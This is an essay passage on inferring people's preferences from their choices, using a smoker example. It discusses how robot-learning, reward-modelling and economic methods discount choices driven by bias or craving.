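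In this model, her choices are also evidence about whether they reflect what she wants. Seven cigarettes and three refusals favour her wanting to smoke by about 36 to 1, far more strongly than ten cigarettes would. Someone driven by a craving would rarely refuse three times, so the refusals make it likely that she was choosing for herself, which makes the seven cigarettes stronger evidence that she wants to smoke.

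For a similar reason, the odds reach 2.6 to 1 after three cigarettes and then fall with each further one. A craving makes an unbroken run of smoking more likely than an ordinary preference does. The odds fall only because the observer considered a single strength of preference. If wanting to smoke also made her 95 per cent likely to smoke each evening, the odds would level off at 5 to 1, which is 1 divided by the 20 per cent.

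Some philosophers would call the craving a desire. On their view, her choices are good evidence of what she wants, and *z* belongs between her desire and what is good for her, though moving it there would not change the arithmetic.

### Why noise is a poor stand-in

If the 20 per cent stands for random choice, the chance of ten cigarettes when *z* is 0 is only 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The two totals become 0.0351 and 0.000197, so the odds are about 178 to 1 in favour of her wanting to smoke.

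Whether *z* = 0 means a craving or random choice matters because the observer doesn't know *z* and has to infer it from the same ten cigarettes. If he knew that *z* was 0, he would give her choices no weight in either case. If he starts with even odds about what she wants and a 20 per cent probability that *z* is 0, the ten cigarettes raise that probability to 87 per cent when *z* = 0 means a craving. They lower it to about 1 per cent when *z* = 0 means random choice, because ten random choices would rarely all be cigarettes.

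Noise spreads probability over every possible pattern of behaviour, but a rival cause, such as a habit or a wish not to offend a friend, can concentrate it on the same pattern that a desire would produce. Lowering β, which assumes noisier choices, therefore protects an observer against mistaking slips for desires, but much less against mistaking rival causes for them. This is why the philosophers' distinction between an unreliable chooser and one who smoked for a reason unconnected with her preference changes the calculation. Allowing for unreliability leaves odds of 178 to 1, while allowing for an unconnected reason leaves almost no evidence of her preference.

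### A robot that doubts its explanations

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people who push the arm. A woman pushes the arm because it is too close to her body, but the program cannot represent distance from people. Her push also moves the arm closer to the table, and the program can represent distance from the table, so an ordinary program infers that she wants the cup near the table.

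Their remedy is to infer β along with the desire. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later applied it to full demonstrations as well. The program keeps a probability for every combination of β and a list of weights, one for each feature of the task. Each list, treated as a vector, has length 1 to fix the scale. If no list explains what the person did, low values of β become more probable for every list. At β = 0, the person's behaviour has no influence, so the program keeps its earlier probabilities for the lists. It could also stop and ask the person what they meant.

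Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee past a laptop while the program considered three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked them to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the program inferred the right weights with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the three features, no set of weights explained the demonstrations well, and the program assigned the lowest values of β.

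This calculation is too slow while someone is pushing the arm. For pushes, the program instead estimates β from wasted effort:

β = k / [ 2λ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ]

Here *u* is the person's push, *u*\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, *k* is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is a constant for how much people mind the effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, but a mostly sideways push that lowers it slightly is inefficient, so the person was probably trying to change something else. The program converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and it learns less from the push when that probability is lower.

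In a study with 12 participants, this method and the ordinary one did about equally well when people corrected a feature in the program's model. When people corrected a feature outside the model, this method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning with it, but they didn't rate the robot as better at understanding them or at finishing the task. Those ratings are to be expected, since a program that ignores a push doesn't learn the desire behind it.

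For pushes, the model includes a two-valued variable much like *z*. When a push is not about a known feature, the probability of its effects does not depend on the weights. But the program gives each push its own variable and detects a problem only when the push fits the known features badly. Bobu and colleagues ran into this limit when they repeated the demonstrations with people in a different starting position. Several people who were protecting their clothes now also happened to avoid the laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

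The smoker raises the same difficulty, because ten cigarettes fit a desire to smoke extremely well. Suppose an observer thinks that β is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10, and that she either wants to smoke or wants not to, with a strength of 1 in either case. After seeing her smoke ten cigarettes, he puts the odds that she wants to smoke at about 1,800 to 1, and the probability that β is 10 at 96 per cent. He now thinks she is almost perfectly rational, so he doesn't discount her choices.

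Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty grows with the number of desires a program can represent, because more inputs will then fit at least one of them. They suggest that only plentiful and varied data can help. They also point out that a low β does not show whether the list of desires is incomplete or the Boltzmann rule is wrong.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a program that discounts a demonstration for one feature at a time. Suppose someone teaching a robot to carry coffee is careful around a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The program keeps what it learned about the laptop and erases what it learned about people. It then asks the teacher to compare two movements that differ in their distance from a person, and tells her to concentrate on that difference. In simulations, starting from the revised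 beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the program could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the revised beliefs and the instructions helped.

To do this, the program has to identify the features that the teacher neglected, partly by measuring how much her demonstrations vary. But if the distance from people varies a lot, she may have forgotten about it or she may not mind. To tell which, the program uses a language model to identify, from a description of the task, the features that are likely to be irrelevant.

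### An AI judge of bias

Horter and colleagues also use a language model as a judge. It reads a question, two responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. A formula then sets β for that one answer:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

The threshold *t* is the value of *D* at which β is 0.5, and *k* determines how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of the two experiments, *t* was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so β dropped sharply, from 0.95 for an answer with a 30 per cent chance of bias to 0.05 for one with a 50 per cent chance.

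Both experiments used multiple-choice questions that psychologists or computer scientists had designed to provoke biases. One set had 205 questions, and the other had about 29,000 covering 29 biases. No people annotated the questions for the experiments. Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who gave three biased answers for every correct one, trained a reward model on those answers, and used it to train a language model.

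| Share of correct answers on the larger set | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Language model without this training | 42.4 |
| Trained with β = 1 for every answer | 1.8 |
| Trained with β set for each answer | 67.6 |

On the smaller set, the model with an adjusted β answered 49.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for models with a fixed β. It also did slightly better than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

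No fixed β could have worked. With three biased answers for every correct one, the best-fitting rewards put the biased response ahead by log 3 divided by β, so changing β for all the answers together only changes the size of the gap. If the biased answers instead have a β of 0.05 and the correct ones a β of 1, the best-fitting rewards put the correct response ahead by about 2.4, even though it is still outnumbered three to one.

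Because this β lies between 0 and 1, it can discount an answer but never reverse it. If all the answers to a question were biased, they would still count as evidence for the biased response, however small their β. The experiments did not test this, because the simulated annotators always gave at least one correct answer per question. Zero is the right lower limit for an annotator whose bias would have led her to the same answer whatever she preferred. It is too high for an annotator who mixed up the two buttons, because her answer is evidence for the response she didn't click, much as Sam's spoonful of wasabi was evidence that she liked avocado.

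The judge has to look at the chosen answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues discounted every answer to a question that might provoke bias, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent when they judged each answer. The smoker's case suggests why. With a 20 per cent chance of a craving, smoking a single cigarette has a weight of 0.65 instead of 1, but a single refusal keeps a weight of 0.97, because a craving would rarely lead to a refusal. Likewise, an answer that avoids the usual mistake about Linda the bank teller is good evidence of what the person answering thinks.

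Judging whether an answer is biased by its content is risky, though, because a model that treats an answer as biased whenever it conflicts with the model's current estimate will discount the answers that could have corrected that estimate.

It is also unclear how much the language model learned from the simulated annotators. The judge picked out the biased answer in 82 per cent of the larger set's validation pairs, compared with the trained model's 68 per cent on the test questions. The judge needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to reach that accuracy, which the researchers used to reverse its verdicts on biases where it usually picked the wrong side. Adjusting β improved the results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, but by one point at most for the four on which it was close to chance. This pattern would be expected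 if most of the useful information came from the judge.

Every question in these experiments had a correct answer, but there is no answer key for whether the smoker wants her cigarettes. Horter and colleagues admit that a language model that overrules people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is good in Linda's case, where the popular answer breaks a law of probability, but weaker where the supposed bias is a preference for enjoying things now.

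### Striking choices from the record

An older proposal from economics sets some choices aside altogether. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) wanted a way for a social planner to take guidance from people whose choices conflict. They describe each situation by the options available and an ancillary condition, which is a feature that may affect what a person chooses but that the planner does not count as relevant to the evaluation. Examples are when the person chooses, the order of the options, and which option is the default.

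Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude some situations and call the rest the welfare-relevant domain. Roughly, *x* ranks above *y* if the person never chooses *y* in that domain when *x* is available. They prove that under weak assumptions this ranking has no cycles.

Suppose the smoker says no when her friend asks in the morning if she wants a cigarette that evening, but says yes whenever he asks in the evening. If the analyst keeps both kinds of choice, neither option ranks above the other. If the analyst excludes the evening choices, abstaining ranks above smoking. Excluding the morning choices instead reverses the order.

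Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict. Some people trust the earlier choice because the person made it at a distance from temptation. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and are content to keep both choices and leave the conflict unresolved.

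Excluding a choice gives it a weight of zero, just as an undercutting defeater does when the observer is certain of it. Their method allows no intermediate weights. If the analyst keeps a single evening on which she chose differently, that evening removes the ranking, however many other evenings support it.

This strictness makes more sense given what the ranking is for. For Bernheim and Rangel, choices guide the planner simply because they are choices, not because they are evidence of a hidden desire, so there is no inner rational agent to reconstruct. This means they can say that the planner should ignore a choice, but not that it misrepresents what someone wants.

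They test whether a condition is ancillary by asking whether it would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time of choice is an ancillary condition, because it would become the time at which the planner chooses. They treat hunger as a circumstance that matters to a person's welfare, not as an ancillary condition.

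A craving seems more like hunger than like the order of the dishes in a cafeteria, because the smoker would feel it in the evening no matter who decided whether she got a cigarette. By this test, the craving is no reason to exclude her evening choices, and an analyst who wants to exclude them needs some other argument. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will exclude different choices, and consider it an advantage that their framework shows exactly where those analysts disagree.

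### Weisberg's objection

In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that standard Bayesian updating cannot handle undercutting. If he is right, the hidden variable *z* looks suspicious, because it seems to handle undercutting.

In *Updating, Undermining, and Perceptual Learning* (2017), Miller sets out the argument with a case about the colour of a bicycle. In a version with red lamps and invented numbers, a man thinks a bicycle is 50 per cent likely to be red and that there is a 20 per cent chance red lamps are shining on it. He treats the two questions as independent because nobody chooses lamps to suit bicycles. When he looks at the bicycle, his experience raises his probability that it is red to 83 per cent.

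Now he has to update his other beliefs. The standard rules are rigid, meaning that when the probability of "red" changes, every probability conditional on "red" stays as it was. This also holds for the version that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey designed for uncertain evidence:

P_new(lamps | red) = P_old(lamps | red) = 0.2

The same is true given that the bicycle is not red. So he still treats the lamps and the colour as independent after looking. If someone then tells him that the lamps are on, his probability that the bicycle is red stays at 83 per cent, although it should return to 50.

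The natural reply is that he updated on the wrong thing. What he learned was that the bicycle *looks* red. Suppose that a red bicycle always looks red, and that one of another colour does so only under the lamps. Then

P(red | looks red) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

P(red | looks red, lamps on) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The bicycle's colour and the lamps are independent until he sees how the bicycle looks, and then they become dependent because either could explain its appearance. Ordinary updating now gives the right answer.

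Philosophers disagree about how much this settles. Miller argues that the updating rule is only one part of a Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that Bayesians who apply their own rule properly face no problem. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, thinks Weisberg has found a real gap and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background theory. The reply is harder to defend if people learn directly from experience that the bicycle is red, without first forming a belief about how it looks.

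An observer in IRL can avoid that difficulty because his evidence is a recorded act. "She smoked" corresponds to "it looks red", "she wants to smoke" to "it is red", and the craving to the lamps. As long as he keeps the record and his model has a variable for the craving, learning about the craving will make her smoking weaker evidence that she wants to smoke.

Weisberg's problem recurs if a program keeps its conclusion but discards the record of the evidence behind it. Bobu and colleagues' program stores only its new estimate of the weights after each push. If it received information an hour later that the woman had stumbled against the arm, it could not remove that push's effect from the estimate. A developer who has a reward model but no longer has the annotators' answers has much the same problem.

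The reply also requires the observer to list the possible defeaters in advance. If he has never considered cravings, he has no variable to change when he hears about one. He could add a variable for "something else", but he would have to say how likely ten cigarettes are if something else is influencing her. Treating it as random choice hardly helps, as the odds of 178 to 1 showed. He can't legitimately have it predict with certainty whatever she did, because the probabilities of all the possible patterns would add up to more than 1. Even if he did, and gave the variable a 20 per cent chance, no behaviour could favour one desire over another by more than 5 to 1.

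### Who says which choices are suspect?

In the terms of the no-free-lunch theorem, *z* selects one of two planners. The first is the Boltzmann rule, and the second produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann used the second kind to prove the theorem. The 20 per cent is therefore a prior probability over planners, and it could not have been inferred from any record of the smoker's behaviour.

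The model also assumes that a craving makes people smoke on 95 per cent of evenings. Under that assumption, an observer who saw her smoke on 73 per cent of evenings for a year could practically rule out the craving. If a craving also made people smoke on 73 per cent of evenings, he could never rule it out, and the odds in favour of her wanting to smoke would stay below 5 to 1 however long he watched.

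Someone else could attach the variable to different choices. Suppose the woman smokes with her friend and refuses cigarettes in front of her doctor. The friend thinks she smokes because of a craving, so he discounts the cigarettes and concludes that she wants to quit. Her brother thinks she refuses out of embarrassment, so he discounts the refusals and concludes that she likes smoking. Both use the same formula, and both can fit the record of her choices equally well.

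Other evidence might help decide between them. A test might show that she is heavily dependent on nicotine, or she might turn out to refuse cigarettes when she is alone. But the brother could accept the test result and say that the craving is simply one of the things she wants. Anyone who denies this is making a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

The three proposals get this assumption from different sources. Bobu and colleagues told participants what to correct, so they knew which pushes concerned an unfamiliar feature. They used those labelled pushes to teach the program what an irrelevant push looks like. Horter and colleagues used the correct answers in their datasets to tune the formula and check the judge. Bernheim and Rangel leave the assumption to the analyst.

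Perhaps the best person to ask which choices to discount is the person who made them. The smoker could tell a machine in the morning to ignore her choices about cigarettes in the evening. But in the evening she might tell it to ignore what she said in the morning, and the machine would then need a further assumption about which instruction to follow.
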